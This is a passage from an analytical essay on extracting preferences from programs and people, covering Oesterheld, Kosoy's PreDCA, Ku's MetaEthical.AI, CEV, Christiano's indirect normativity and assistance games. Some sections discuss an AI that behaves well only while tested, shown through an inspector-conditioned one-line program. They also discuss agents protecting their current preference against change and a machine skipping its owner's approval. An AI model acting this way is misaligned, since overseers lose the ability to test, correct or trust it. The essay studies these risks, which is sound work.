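Nesov accepted that either approach might conceivably work. He preferred his own because programs and strategies are well-understood mathematical objects, while nobody could yet say exactly what "all mathematical structures" includes. That's a reasonable argument for starting there, but it doesn't show that the remaining step is possible. Nesov said he wasn't confident his approach would lead anywhere, but it was the best one he knew of.

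## Is there a procedure that takes a program and returns its preference?

In another LessWrong discussion, Nesov sketched a way to extract a person's preference. The first step is to collect many simple events in the person's life, real and hypothetical, including how the person would respond to abstract problems on reflection. The second is to look for the formal definition of a goal that best explains those events as decisions in pursuit of that goal. He guessed that the role goals play in decisions is a better guide to what those goals are than the words people use to describe them.

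This sounds like revealed preference, and Nesov's questioner pointed out that most of our noble-sounding goals conflict with what we do. Nesov answered that approving of a behaviour is also a kind of decision, and so is approving of a method for extrapolating preferences. As in his comment about the blue robot, he counted only actions a person takes because of their expected effects, so a sneeze is not evidence of what someone prefers.

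### The garbage objection

The questioner then objected that such a method always has to answer, because an AI that serves people needs to know whether outcome X is better than outcome Y and can't reply that the question is confused. But a method that always answers could also produce a yes or no to the old puzzle about whether a tree makes a sound when it falls in an empty forest. That answer would clearly be garbage, so the questioner asked why anyone should trust the method's answers about human preferences.

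Nesov replied that his method would not apply to the question about the tree. The method starts from actions, such as pressing certain keys on a keyboard, and looks for the goal they would serve. A few keystrokes aren't enough to identify a goal, and we couldn't learn what the word "sound" means from a goal that fitted somebody's remarks about trees.

That deals with the tree, but a search for the best explanation always finds one, even if every explanation is bad. It would find a goal for a brick, and for the stamp collector with circular preferences. In a similar discussion, a critic pointed out that deducing the utility function of something that maximises utility is very different from assigning one to an agent that has none. So a good procedure should also measure how well its best explanation fits, and sometimes its output should be that the program has no preference. Three researchers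 have written out procedures in enough detail to check whether they do this.

### Preferences in a grid of cells

Oesterheld (2015), in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, begins without any agents or programs. His world is a cellular automaton, a collection of cells that each have one of a few states and that all change together by a fixed rule. A structure is any finite group of cells in particular states. An agent in this world would be a structure, but so is every meaningless patch of cells. Oesterheld wants to know which utility function u a structure has, where u assigns a number to each possible history of the whole world. For a structure str that exists at time step i, he uses Bayes' theorem:

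```
P(u | str@i) = P(str@i | u) · P(u) / P(str@i)
```

P(u) is the plausibility of the utility function u before considering the structure, and Oesterheld suggests a simplicity prior for it. P(str@i | u) is the probability that an approximately rational chooser trying to maximise u would have put this structure there at that moment. P(str@i) is that probability averaged over all utility functions.

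Oesterheld says that a purely physical world contains no "true intentions" behind a structure, so he treats the structure's goal as the goal of an imaginary entity that selected it. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) takes a similar approach but uses a simpler kind of goal, in which the system behaves as if it were trying to maximize the probability of a certain event.

Suppose a structure has two cells, each on or off, which allows four patterns. We consider only two utility functions. One has a prior of 0.8 and values all histories equally. The other has a prior of 0.2 and rewards an effect that "both on" produces much better than the other patterns do. An indifferent chooser picks each pattern with probability 0.25, while a chooser who wants the effect picks "both on" with probability 0.7 and each of the others with probability 0.1. Finding both cells on raises the probability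 that the structure wants the effect from 0.2 to 0.14/0.34, or about 0.41, while finding any other pattern lowers it to about 0.09.

If all four patterns produced the effect equally well, finding one of them would not be evidence of a preference for that effect. Entropy, for example, increases with or without ordinary objects, so Oesterheld doesn't have to say that they want to increase it.

The output is a probability for every utility function. Oesterheld then defines the welfare of a structure in a history h as the average of the utilities, weighted by those probabilities:

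```
welfare(str@i) = Σ P(u | str@i) · u(h)
```

Oesterheld's ethical theory adds up this welfare for every structure that exists. Meaningless structures should not distort the total, because nearly all of their probability should go to constant utility functions, which never favour one history over another. This is a sensible reply to the garbage objection, but it may not work in practice, because a world contains vastly more meaningless patches than agents. Even if each patch has only a small probability of a non-constant utility function, the patches can add up to more than all the agents. Oesterheld lists trivial agents with trivial preferences among the possible flaws.

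### How many other strategies would do as well?

Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, developed a measure that starts from programs. Kosoy and Appel, in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, measure how intelligent a program is, relative to a given goal, by comparing its strategy with random ones. Kosoy used the idea in a later proposal called PreDCA (Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance), for an AI that would identify its user and infer what the user wants. Suppose a program G follows the strategy G\*, and U is a candidate for its utility function. Then

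```
g(G | U)     = −log Pr[ U(π) ≥ U(G*) ]
weight of U  = 2^(−K(U)) / Pr[ U(π) ≥ U(G*) ]
```

Here U(π) is the utility the world would have if a program in G's place followed the strategy π. The probability is the chance that a strategy drawn at random from some baseline distribution would do at least as well as G's own. K(U) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the utility function. A candidate's probability of being G's utility function is proportional to its weight, so a goal is more likely to be G's if it is simple and few strategies would serve it as well as G does.

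Take a program that answers yes or no in ten situations. It has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible strategies, and we give each the same baseline probability. Candidate A takes 6 bits to describe, and no other strategy serves it as well as the program's own. Candidate B takes only 1 bit, but a quarter of all strategies serve it at least as well. The table adds three absurd goals, which correspond roughly to the degenerate explanations that Armstrong and Mindermann found:

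| Candidate goal | Bits to describe it | Share of strategies that do at least as well | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 6 | 1 in 1,024 | 16 |
| B | 1 | 1 in 4 | 2 |
| Doing exactly what the program does | 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 1 |
| No preference at all | 1 | All | 1/2 |
| The opposite of A | 7 | All | 1/128 |

If these are the only candidates, A has about 82% of the total weight. B is simpler, but it gets little credit for fit because it is easy to serve. The goal that only describes the program's strategy fits perfectly, but picking one strategy out of 1,024 takes 10 bits, which exactly cancels the credit for fit. The opposite of A gets little weight because the formula assumes that a program is more likely to serve its goal well than badly.

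Kosoy also uses g(G | U) − K(U) to measure how much of an agent the program is. With logarithms to base 2, this is the logarithm of the weight, so it is 4 for candidate A. If no candidate scores much above 0, we can say that the program has no preference worth extracting, which answers the garbage objection.

This works for simple cases such as the fruit programs from earlier. The one-line ranking program could have returned an apple or a pear. Preferring apples takes 1 bit to describe and half of the possible strategies serve it, so the weight is 1 and the score is 0. The constant program gets the same result. But for the version that chooses from any stock of twenty fruits, picking one ordering takes about 61 bits, while picking one strategy from all those available takes more than three million, so the ordering has an extremely large weight. Dennett's standard gave the same three verdicts.

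### Which strategies count as random?

The cancellation works only if the program's strategy takes 10 bits to describe. Suppose the program answers yes in every situation, and this strategy takes only 3 bits to describe. The goal of always answering yes then has a weight of 2⁻³ × 1,024, or 128, and beats every candidate in the table. A reader of one summary of PreDCA raised the same problem for people. If it takes fewer bits to specify a person's brain than to pick out that person's actions from all possible actions, the winning goal may be to act exactly as that brain would.

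*Infra-Bayesian physicalism* recommends a simplicity prior for the baseline too, which makes simple strategies more common among the random ones. If "always yes" has a baseline probability of about 1/8, the goal of always saying yes again has a weight of about 1, and the program gets no credit for being easy to describe.

This remedy has a drawback, which a reader pointed out for a related measure in Kosoy's *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*. A program that consists of a short general-purpose planner and a description of its goal is hardly longer than the description alone, so a very capable planner can get a low score for agency. Kosoy replied that she was aware of this, and that a more realistic measure would also have to account for how much computation a program needs. That seems right, because a short planner that searches every possible plan takes an enormous amount of time. Orseau and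 colleagues needed a similar correction to tell agents from devices.

Another critic doubts that simple utility functions are the right thing to look for. The computation in a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, could probably also be described as minimising some fairly concise mathematical function. But that function would be about weights and intermediate numbers, and we would learn little from it about what the characters in the model's text want.

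### Finding the user

The AI in PreDCA isn't told which program a person is, so it uses its hypotheses about physics and about what programs output to work out which programs the world is running. Roughly, the world runs a program if a different output from that program would make the world look different. For example, if a computer tests whether a huge number is prime and displays the result, a different result would change the display.

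The AI then looks for its precursors, the agents that could have prevented it from existing by acting differently. Infinitely many programs would produce the behaviour of any given precursor, so the AI picks the one with the highest g(G | U) − K(U). It also needs a classifier to rule out precursors that are not its user, and Kosoy admits that she has no concrete plan for one. Finally, the AI adopts the preference its user had before the AI existed, so it can't make its job easier by changing what the user wants.

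The theory behind PreDCA also restricts which preferences an agent can have. Under its monotonicity principle, an agent can never be worse off because the universe runs more computations. If an agent cares only about the experiences of being in a red room and being in a green room, then having both experiences must be at least as good as having one, and having neither must be the worst outcome. In general, destroying everything must be the worst possible outcome, and adding a separate world can never make things worse.

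Many people would disagree. A person might think it better for a world to end than for everyone in it to be tortured forever, and an agent that satisfies the principle can't have that preference. Kosoy calls this the strongest objection to the theory. She and Appel suggest several replies. They think the most plausible is that people are not perfect "physicalists". Another is that something else might follow death, so an agent can rank death above the worst case. They also consider accepting the principle along with its odd consequences. The objection is serious for preference extraction, because the procedure would have to misreport the preferences of anyone who thinks some worlds are worse than nothing.

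### From a brain to its considered values

June Ku's MetaEthical.AI is a definition in the form of a program, written in the little-known language setlX. In *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment*, Ku assumes unlimited computing power and a complete low-level causal model of the world and of the adult human brains in it. The main function takes the world model and the set of brain models and returns a utility function for the AI.

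The program first infers what each brain believes and wants by looking for a decision algorithm, a description in terms of degrees of belief and preferences, that satisfies three criteria. The algorithm's structure must match the brain's causal processes. The algorithm should also compress the brain's behaviour as well as possible. Finally, it should be charitable, meaning that it represents the brain's owner as coherent and as choosing sensible means to their ends.

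We next have to work out what those beliefs and preferences are about, and we can't just look at what usually causes them. In an example from the discussion under *25 Min Talk on MetaEthical.AI with Questions from Stuart Armstrong* (2021), an observer who first met humans in their ancestral environment might conclude that they value nutritious food. Those humans had basically the same brains as ours, but their environment was different. Ku thinks that the simplest systems have beliefs and desires only about their own sensory states. A system warrants a more ambitious interpretation if it reasons about causes, so that "the cause of these sensations" explains its behaviour better than "these sensations" does. Soares's robot would probably qualify, since it predicts what its inventory will contain and is indifferent to its counter.

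Ku then idealises the preferences. The program considers many ways a person's values could develop. It gives more weight to those that better satisfy the person's higher-order criteria, the standards by which people decide what to value, and less weight to those that distort the person's values in unrelated ways. If a smoker wants to be rid of her craving, her idealised values would leave it out, because her own standards reject it. A reader asked how anyone could measure whether a distortion is unrelated, and how large it is. The answer determines how far the idealised person may depart from the real one.

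According to *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley*, the program then restates everyone's considered values in terms of events in the world and looks for a kind of centre of gravity between them. Since the program only ranked outcomes, one reader asked how it would choose between a middling outcome and a gamble with equal chances of the best and the worst. Ku agreed that the rankings would probably have to cover lotteries too. She also said that the first version takes the ontology of the world as given, so it doesn't yet deal with the kind of crisis de Blanc described.

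### Code, assumptions and mistakes

All three procedures need assumptions about rationality that nobody can get from observation alone, as Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem would lead us to expect. They make different ones:

| | Oesterheld | Kosoy | Ku |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What the procedure examines | A physical structure and how well it serves a goal | Mainly a program's strategy | A brain's causal structure and its responses to all possible inputs |
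| Main assumptions | An approximately rational chooser selected the structure, and simple goals are likelier | A program serves its goal better than most strategies would, and simple goals are likelier | The right interpretation makes a person coherent and rational, and the person's own standards show which values to keep |
| Treatment of mistakes | Allowed by the word "approximately", to an unspecified degree | They lower the score and leave the goal partly ambiguous | Idealisation should remove those the person's standards reject |

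Only Ku's procedure is likely to treat the two fruit programs differently, because a decision algorithm with two utilities can match the structure of the ranking program but not the constant program. But Ku designed the procedure for adult human brains, and neither program has any standards for it to idealise.

Kosoy's measure gives the two fruit programs the same score, but she denies that it is purely behaviourist. The agents in her theory can use an outside computer, and their strategies include the calculations they run on it. Two agents that give the same answers can therefore have different strategies if they ran different calculations. Kosoy says that in a sense the strategy reflects an agent's conscious thoughts. The measure can thus take account of some of an agent's inner workings, but only those it runs on the outside computer.

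Mistakes are harder to deal with. Suppose the earlier example has 100 situations, and candidate A still takes 6 bits and rewards the program for each right answer. The program gets 90 right and 10 wrong. Only about one strategy in 2⁵⁶ would do at least as well, so A has a weight of about 2⁵⁰. A program's goal can therefore stand out even if the program makes some mistakes.

But the goal could also be "A, except in those ten situations, where the opposite is right". If the ten situations have nothing in common, listing them takes about 44 bits. The new goal then takes about 50 bits, fits the program perfectly, and also has a weight of about 2⁵⁰. The procedure therefore can't distinguish a program that made ten mistakes from one that wanted ten exceptions.

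The problem gets worse if the mistakes follow a pattern. Suppose that all ten happen in the evening, the other 90 situations are in the daytime, and "except in the evening" takes only 10 bits to add. The goal "A, except in the evening" then has a weight of 2⁸⁴ and outweighs plain A by a factor of about 17 billion. With a simplicity prior for the baseline, this advantage mostly disappears, since strategies with simple exceptions are then common too. But the formula still gives us no clear reason to call the evening behavior a mistake.

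People's mistakes often follow patterns, as in the anchoring experiments. If someone smokes only in the evening and regrets it every morning, this procedure returns a preference for smoking in the evening. Kosoy doesn't assume that people are perfect agents, and she suspects that their imperfections make their utility functions somewhat ambiguous. She suggests that the AI could resolve the ambiguity arbitrarily, or perhaps by being cautious. Caution seems much better than an arbitrary choice here, because the competing goals can lead to opposite actions every evening.

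Ku's procedure has more evidence to use, since the smoker's regret suggests a standard by which she judges her own wants. It can still give the wrong answer if her standards come from a mistake, such as the belief that she doesn't deserve to enjoy anything.

### What uncomputability rules out

All three procedures rely on Kolmogorov complexity or a similar measure of simplicity, which no program can compute for every object. To be certain that a description is the shortest, we would have to know that no shorter program produces the same object. Some of the shorter programs may still be running, and because of the halting problem, we can't always determine whether they will ever stop and produce it.

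No program can take an arbitrary program and return the exact weights of its possible goals. Rice's theorem also rules out a general method for deciding what a program prefers, if its preference depends only on its strategy. For the program with ten situations, we can still run it on each one and compare its strategy with the other 1,023 under any candidate goal we can evaluate, so only the lengths of the descriptions remain uncertain.

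We can approximate those lengths only from above. If we run all short programs for longer, we may find shorter descriptions of a goal, but the descriptions we have already found remain valid, so a candidate's estimated weight can only rise. Suppose a candidate D fits the ten-situation program as well as A does, and its shortest known description takes 9 bits, so its weight is 2. If somebody then finds a 4-bit description, the weight rises to 64 and D overtakes A. We can't generally know whether an even shorter description remains to be found.

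Researchers can avoid the uncertainty by restricting the problem. If they choose a language for describing goals and limit both the length of the descriptions and how long programs may run, a finite number of cases remains. MacDermott and colleagues restrict the problem similarly by letting an observer choose the target variables, and they provide algorithms for computing their measure.

A computable procedure may still need too much computation to be practical. Ku knows of no uncomputable step in MetaEthical.AI apart from Kolmogorov complexity, which a finite approximation could replace, but says the computation needed for the rest may be "super-duper exponentially exponential". A large part of the problem is that the procedure uses the program's responses to all possible inputs. There are too many of these, which is also why nobody could build Block's machine. Sampling strategies at random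 would help with Kosoy's measure when a quarter of them serve a goal as well as the program does, but for the program with twenty fruits we would never find one that did.

We also can't easily test such definitions before relying on them. Oesterheld notes that because his formula is uncomputable, it is hard to tell whether trivial agents dominate the total. Ku wrote automated tests for about 42% of the procedures in MetaEthical.AI, mostly the easier ones, because code written for an infinitely powerful computer is hard to test on a real one.

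Perhaps nobody needs to carry out the procedure, though. Kosoy intends the formulas in PreDCA as definitions that designers could give to an AI unchanged, and the AI would make better and better guesses about what they imply. In an older LessWrong discussion, a participant suggested something similar for an operator that takes a description of an agent and returns its utility function. A critic objected that this was an engineering problem and that a definition is no substitute for a construction. The participant answered that the AI would receive the definition as its goal and estimate the expected values it needed.

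That answer seems reasonable as far as computation goes. Mathematicians often learn a lot about quantities that no general method can compute, and a capable AI could presumably do the same. But it makes the definition more important. If the formula counts the smoker's evening cigarettes as something she wants, a better approximation will only make the AI more confident that she wants them.

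## Why does the difference matter when specifying the goals of a friendly AI?

An AI that shops for the smoker has to either buy cigarettes or leave them out, and its designers have to decide in advance how it will determine what she wants. They might be able to avoid defining preference by having the AI copy what people do, relying on it to understand what people mean, or testing it until it behaves well. The case for defining preference rests on the claim that all three approaches can fail, and that claim is strongest for testing.

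### Copying what people do

Yudkowsky illustrates the problem with copying a person's choices using the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and has to choose between two boxes. Fred guesses that the diamond is in box A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in box B. In one sense, which Yudkowsky calls Fred's volition, he wanted box B all along. He would have chosen it if he had known where the diamond was, and he will later wish he had. A helper who knows where the diamond is could tell him, open both boxes, move the diamond to box A, or let him learn from the mistake. A machine that has only learned to choose as Fred chooses will pick box A, because the record of his choices shows which boxes he picked but not that he wanted a diamond.

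Copying human choices has a real advantage for ordinary work, because people have long experience of living with human failings and a machine that shares them is at least familiar. But copying is weakest where designers most need help, in situations where nobody has ever acted. Friendly AI was meant to cover systems far beyond human ability, which would face such situations. In them, a machine has to generalize from the recorded choices, and how it does so depends on the purpose it inferred from them. The agent that ran past the coin had generalized wrongly from its training levels.

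### Understanding without wanting

*The problem of pseudofriendliness* describes an AI whose goal is to stop the people on an island from drowning as the sea rises. It could tie them all to giant stakes, safely above the water but unable to move. The post treats this as a mismatch between two "interpretation systems", the AI's and a human's. Each takes a goal, a partial description of the world, and returns the state of the world to aim for. The AI has misinterpreted the goal if its result differs from the human's.

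One participant in the discussion argued that the real difficulty is making machines understand what we want them to do, which would seem to call for a cleverer AI. Nesov replied that understanding is neither sufficient nor necessary. A machine might understand you perfectly and still use the atoms in your body for something else.

A chess program that models its opponent is a harmless example. It may predict that the opponent wants to trap its queen, then rank its own moves by how well they prevent this. If a programmer improves the model of the opponent, the program plays better, but it doesn't start wanting the opponent to win.

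As people often point out, any machine clever enough to be dangerous would probably realise that nobody wanted the result of its actions. But this would change what it does only if it already ranked its actions by what people want. The designers could add the instruction "do what we mean", but they would then have to define "mean" in code, which may be as hard as defining "want".

This part of the argument is somewhat dated, because it assumed that programmers would have to write the goals of a simple AI before the AI knew enough to use an idea like "what people want". A language model learns a great deal about how people talk about their wants before its developers train it as an assistant, so they can try to direct the training at ideas it already has. That helps with the timing problem, but it doesn't guarantee that those ideas will guide the model's actions. The probes that found something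 like utilities inside language models didn't show that those ideas guide the models' actions either.

### Passing the test

Nesov thought designers couldn't test a machine thoroughly enough to leave its inner workings alone, partly because people don't know exactly what their own preference is and so wouldn't recognise it in the machine's behaviour. He also thought a capable machine would behave well for as long as it expected people to judge it by its behaviour, then go back to making paperclips once they gave it the "green light".

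A program can pass every test and fail afterwards without any cunning:

```
return "apple" if inspector_present else "pear"
```

This program produces an apple in each of a thousand inspections, so an inspector can't distinguish it from the constant program without reading the line. In a trained network, the condition might be anything that happens to separate the tests from ordinary use, such as the position of a coin.

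Strictly speaking, the gap is between the program's tested behaviour and its complete strategy, so even someone who thinks that behaviour determines preference should worry about it. Knowing what the program wants would help us predict its behaviour in untested situations. If we knew that it returned apples because it ranked them above pears, we could predict what it would do with no inspector in the room.

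A participant called rwallace answered that designers could simply avoid programming a machine to deceive them. Nesov replied that any autonomous agent tends to protect its current preference, unless its designers understand this tendency well enough to prevent it. In response, rwallace said that no human and no program ever written was autonomous by that definition. He may well have been right about existing programs, but the argument doesn't depend on deception, as the one-line example shows. Better tests can expose accidental failures, which developers can often fix with more varied training, as with the coin. More tests are less useful against a system that can recognise a test, because it may recognise the new ones too.

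### A translator that does not understand

Nesov concluded that the task is to preserve human preference, and that designers don't have to understand what they preserve. He compared it to translating a computer program. For example, a program might search for an even number greater than 2 that isn't the sum of two primes, and stop if it finds one. Nobody knows whether it will ever stop. A translator can still convert it into another programming language by replacing each operation, such as adding or comparing, with one that has the same effect. The new program will stop if and only if the old one does. Whoever writes the translator has to know what "add" means in both languages but doesn't have to know anything about prime numbers.

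Designers would need a correct way to give an AI a preference in the form in which people already have it. The AI could then work out what the preference implies, including for the distant future. Nesov thought a machine that shared our goals would solve the theoretical problem even if it were only "at a cockroach level".

rwallace objected that a cockroach couldn't share our goals because it lacks the machinery to understand them. Nesov pointed out that people also understand their own goals very poorly. That is true, but a system that shares our goals still needs an internal way to rank the options we care about, and a cockroach probably couldn't rank two systems of law.

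The longer dispute was about testing. rwallace argued that programmers must debug a compiler on a series of harder and harder programs before it can handle a complex one, and that a general AI would be astronomically more difficult than a compiler. Nesov answered that translation is modular. If the languages are small and the meaning of every operation is clear, a representative set of trivial tests can be enough for a giant program to run correctly the first time. His examples included the lambda calculus, a minimal notation for functions. rwallace replied that by Nesov's standard nothing is specified clearly enough, including programming languages and pure mathematics. He suggested that Nesov try writing a real compiler before they continued the discussion.

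The history of compilers supports both Nesov and rwallace. Xavier Leroy and colleagues built CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that its translations behave as the original programs do. In 2011, researchers at the University of Utah tested a range of C compilers on randomly generated programs and found errors in all of them, but none in the part of CompCert that the proof covered. Nesov was right that a translator can be reliable on programs nobody has tried, and rwallace was right about how translators usually turn out. But Leroy's proof needed formal definitions of both languages, and nobody has such a definition for the brain.

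The analogy also has a weakness that rwallace didn't mention. A correct translator preserves bugs. If a programmer added two numbers where she meant to subtract them, the translated program adds them too. A whole person translated this way would still smoke in the evening and pick box A, which takes us back to copying. Nesov didn't want that. He said in the same discussion that preference is not about likes or wants, and even less about actual actions. But then the translator has to separate the preference from everything else in the person, and someone has to understand preference well enough to tell it how.

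### Is there anything precise to preserve?

According to rwallace, people have no single precise preference. They violate transitivity, keep to ethical constraints, and change their preferences in response to experience and argument. They even seek out experiences likely to change them. Nesov granted most of this and asked whether these traits were good. By "preference" he meant the standard behind such judgments, so if it would be better for people to be more consistent, their preference already favours consistency.

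But rwallace said he didn't want to become consistent in Nesov's sense. Nesov answered that whatever rwallace did want was implicitly a consistent statement about all time. As an example, rwallace said he would prefer people not to die but wouldn't use force on anyone who chose to. Nesov replied that this was just a wish with a condition, and that an AI can compute conditions.

Another participant worried that an AI that preserved human values would prevent new ones from developing. He said that love is a recent discovery in evolutionary terms. Nesov said that if stopping moral growth is undesirable, then human preference by definition doesn't include stopping it. The participant called this a tautology, and Nesov answered that sane definitions usually are. Nesov also responded to the complaint that it is tricky to reason from a hypothetical Friendly AI when the question is whether one is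 possible. He said that people do the same in school geometry, where they assume that they have drawn a figure, work out what properties it must have, and then construct it. This method is respectable, but it can't guarantee that a construction exists. For centuries, people could assume that they had divided an arbitrary angle into three equal parts and derive properties of the result, but in 1837 Pierre Wantzel proved that no compass-and-straightedge construction can divide every angle this way.

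The hardest objection for Nesov to answer seems to be that a person may have no unique ranking of outcomes. Thornley and colleagues' agents have no preference between short and long runs and still work well, so a gap in a ranking isn't necessarily an error that reflection would correct. A procedure that always returned a complete ranking would have to fill such gaps with comparisons the person never made.

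As an alternative, rwallace proposed building an AI in stages, developing what it does together with how it does it. By the time anyone trusted it to act in the world, it would already have many constraints built in, so nobody would have to gamble on writing a perfect utility function.

### Naming a process instead of a goal

In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) argue that writing the goal down directly looks hopeless. They imagine a Golem Genie that gives you fifty years to supply a consistent set of moral principles, which it will then enforce literally throughout the universe. If you tell it to maximise pleasure, it fills the universe with copies of the smallest possible mind, each repeating its most pleasurable experience. It painlessly kills everyone if you tell it to minimise human suffering.

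Telling a powerful machine to satisfy people's desires is no safer, because people's preferences are incoherent and conflict with one another. Muehlhauser and Helm think the machine could probably satisfy more desires by rewiring people to want only to lie quietly on the ground. Yudkowsky argues that lists of moral principles have a similar problem, because human psychology has hundreds of drives and a machine with ten commandments would at best respect rough versions of ten of them and ignore the rest.

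Indirect specification instead defines the goal as the result of a process, much as "the winner of the next election" refers to a person nobody can yet name. In Yudkowsky's Coherent Extrapolated Volition, the best-known proposal of this kind, the AI would work out what people would wish for "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together.

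Fred only needs to know more to choose box B instead of box A. Yudkowsky also imagines a harder case in which Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is doing it to protect others. The AI looks into Fred's mind and finds that his real motive is hatred. It also finds that Fred thinks hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow his hatred. If Fred hated less, the plan would horrify him, so the AI does not count the killing as part of his volition.

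Yudkowsky uses three provisional measures of how far to trust an extrapolation of a person's volition. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as he is now. Spread is how unpredictable the result is. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when someone would refuse a banana if he got one and complain if he didn't. When the AI combines many people's volitions, a strong and unmuddled wish held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak and muddled one held by 60%.

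The AI would also need more agreement to make something happen than to prevent it. Suppose our distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. Yudkowsky thinks this is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes.

He intended this only as a starting point. If people would, on reflection, prefer a different procedure, the system should replace itself with that one, and if they would prefer no such system, it should shut down. He also warned that he might abandon the idea within a year.

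The proposal openly depends on the difference between what people do and what they want, since Yudkowsky puts the actual decision at "ground zero" and measures distance from there. But somebody has to choose which changes to Fred count as extrapolation, and that choice is a normative assumption. Yudkowsky admits that a designer could call it extrapolation to imagine Fred replaced by a potted plant and read his wishes from the waving leaves. Fred would object, but he might also object to some of the wiser people he could become, so his present objections can't be the only standard. Yudkowsky also allows that different reasonable starting definitions may lead to different final ones. Critics add that a person's values may depend on the order in which he learns things, in which case extrapolation may have no single result.

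### A person in a box

*A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) tried to make the process mathematically precise. Christiano didn't consider his proposal an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI, but as far as he knew, it was the first precisely specified goal that wouldn't obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions.

erabinov (2023), in *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem*, gives a plain account of it. The designers specify a mathematical model of one person's brain and an environment in which that brain would spend centuries thinking about what is good. The goal is whatever utility function the brain comes up with. In the same way, "the number of primes below 2 to the power 2¹⁰⁰" defines a number exactly without telling anyone how to calculate it in practice.

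According to the discussion under *Formalizing Value Extrapolation*, Christiano's LessWrong post, the imagined process would really output a single number, which the AI would try to make as high as possible. (Nesov's world program has the same form.) The AI wouldn't need to run the process, because it could reason about the likely output and conclude, for example, that torturing people probably wouldn't raise the number.

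One participant doubted that the definition itself would support this conclusion. If the designers supply only a cryptographic hash (a short fingerprint) of the person's brain scan, the definition is still exact, because it can include a search through every possible scan for one that matches. But a real AI can't carry out that search, so it can't learn from the formula that torture is bad. An earlier commenter had hoped that the AI would realise roughly what the definition was about, then learn more by watching people or asking them. That may well happen with a capable AI, but the definition's precision doesn't ensure it. There is also a danger that the AI would take over enormous resources to calculate the number before it had worked out that people mattered.

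Other readers worried about the person. One imagined kidnapping somebody, putting him in a box, and telling him to spend the rest of his life deciding whether to cure Brad of cancer. After ten years, the reader said, he might be mentally ill, or give the wrong answer out of spite. Christiano replied that the person would have unlimited computing power and would probably first create a very pleasant environment and some company. The reader answered that the person might then enjoy himself and put off the question forever.

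erabinov argues that every detail of the model is an ethical decision in disguise. Hungry people are less charitable, which is a reason to leave hunger out, but the capacity to be hungry may also be part of what makes people care about others. *Extrapolating values without outsourcing* complains that the proposal leaves the real work to simulated people, when researchers could study the human decision procedure and idealise it by its own standards. Ku later attempted something like this.

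These objections are hard to answer because Christiano still defines the goal by behaviour, as what a model of a person would do in excellent conditions. Spite, boredom and hunger can all affect what a person does without being part of what he wants. Better conditions should reduce his mistakes, but they don't show which of his answers are mistakes.

### Recognising a corrupted preference

Wei Dai asked Nesov how anyone would know that an extracted preference was the right one, since a subtle bug in the theory or the code might have corrupted it. Nesov didn't expect an explicit result that people could inspect. He thought the system would take in the preference from its surroundings and act on it, so its designers would have to understand the method well beforehand, probably with the help of simple examples.

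Wei Dai wondered how simple the examples would be, and suggested a hydrogen atom, a DNA molecule and a microbe. Nesov answered that an atom might be no simpler than a person, because scientists can keep finding more detail in it. He said a simple example should be a closed world, such as a computer model that doesn't interact with anything outside it.

Wei Dai's worry is serious because a corrupted preference can look orderly. Yudkowsky wanted failures to be visible, so his young AI would stop and call a programmer if it found too much spread or muddle. A misplaced minus sign might not trigger this check, because it would reverse the person's whole ranking, and the reversed ranking would be as complete and transitive as the correct one.

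Nesov's closed worlds would help here. The designers could run the method on the program that ranks twenty fruits. They wrote that program, so they know the right answer and would easily notice a reversed sign. Researchers did something similar when they trained a hidden objective into a language model and had four teams look for it. But a method can work on programs like these and still treat the smoker's evening habit as something she wants, because the fruit program has no habits that could be mistaken for wants. The designers could write a test program with habits, but they would then have to decide for themselves which ones were mistakes.

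### Uncertainty as a safeguard

The computer scientist Stuart Russell proposes that a machine's only objective should be to realise human preferences, and that it should begin without knowing what they are and learn about them mainly from human behaviour. An assistance game is a mathematical version of this idea in which a person and a machine work towards the same goal, but only the person knows what it is.

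Uncertainty gives the machine a reason to let people stop it. Suppose a machine can book a trip that is worth 10 to its owner with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Booking at once is worth 2 on average, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the machine asks first and the owner approves only good trips, the average is 6. But if the owner gives the wrong answer with probability e, the average value of asking is

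```
0.6 · (1 − e) · 10 + 0.4 · e · (−10) = 6 − 10e
```

If the owner's answers are wrong more than 40% of the time, the machine does better by booking without asking. It also gains nothing by asking if it is already certain the trip is good. So the machine will let its owner stop it only while it is unsure what the owner prefers and trusts the owner's answers.

The error rate is part of the owner's planner, so the machine can't learn it from the answers alone. So although nobody has to write down a preference in an assistance game, the designer still has to assume something about how preferences lead to actions.

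### Standards for a role

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan and three co-authors argue that preferences are the wrong target for alignment. They think that a preference ranking leaves out much of what people mean by values such as kindness, and that people may hold values they can't compare on a single scale. They also deny that a rational agent has to maximise expected utility. They propose that an AI system should instead meet standards suited to its social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, and that the people affected should negotiate those standards.

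This fits how we treat human professionals. A patient needs a doctor who follows the standards of medicine, but the doctor doesn't have to share all her preferences. The proposal also allows for people whose preference rankings are incomplete. The difference between doing and wanting still matters in two places, though. Negotiators can make mistakes, so someone has to judge whether their agreement reflects what they want. And a patient relies on her doctor to follow the standards when nobody is checking, which depends on what the doctor cares about as well as on what the standards require.

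AI companies have begun to write such standards down. On 21 January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models. *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* (Mor, Abend and colleagues) reports that the document is 84 pages long and names Claude as its main audience. A company spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that models need to understand why people want them to behave in certain ways if they are to use good judgment in new situations. The constitution also contains some fixed rules, such as a ban on helping with bioweapons. OpenAI's counterpart, the Model Spec, was first published in 2024 and relies more on an order of authority, in which OpenAI's own rules override developers' instructions, which in turn override users' instructions.

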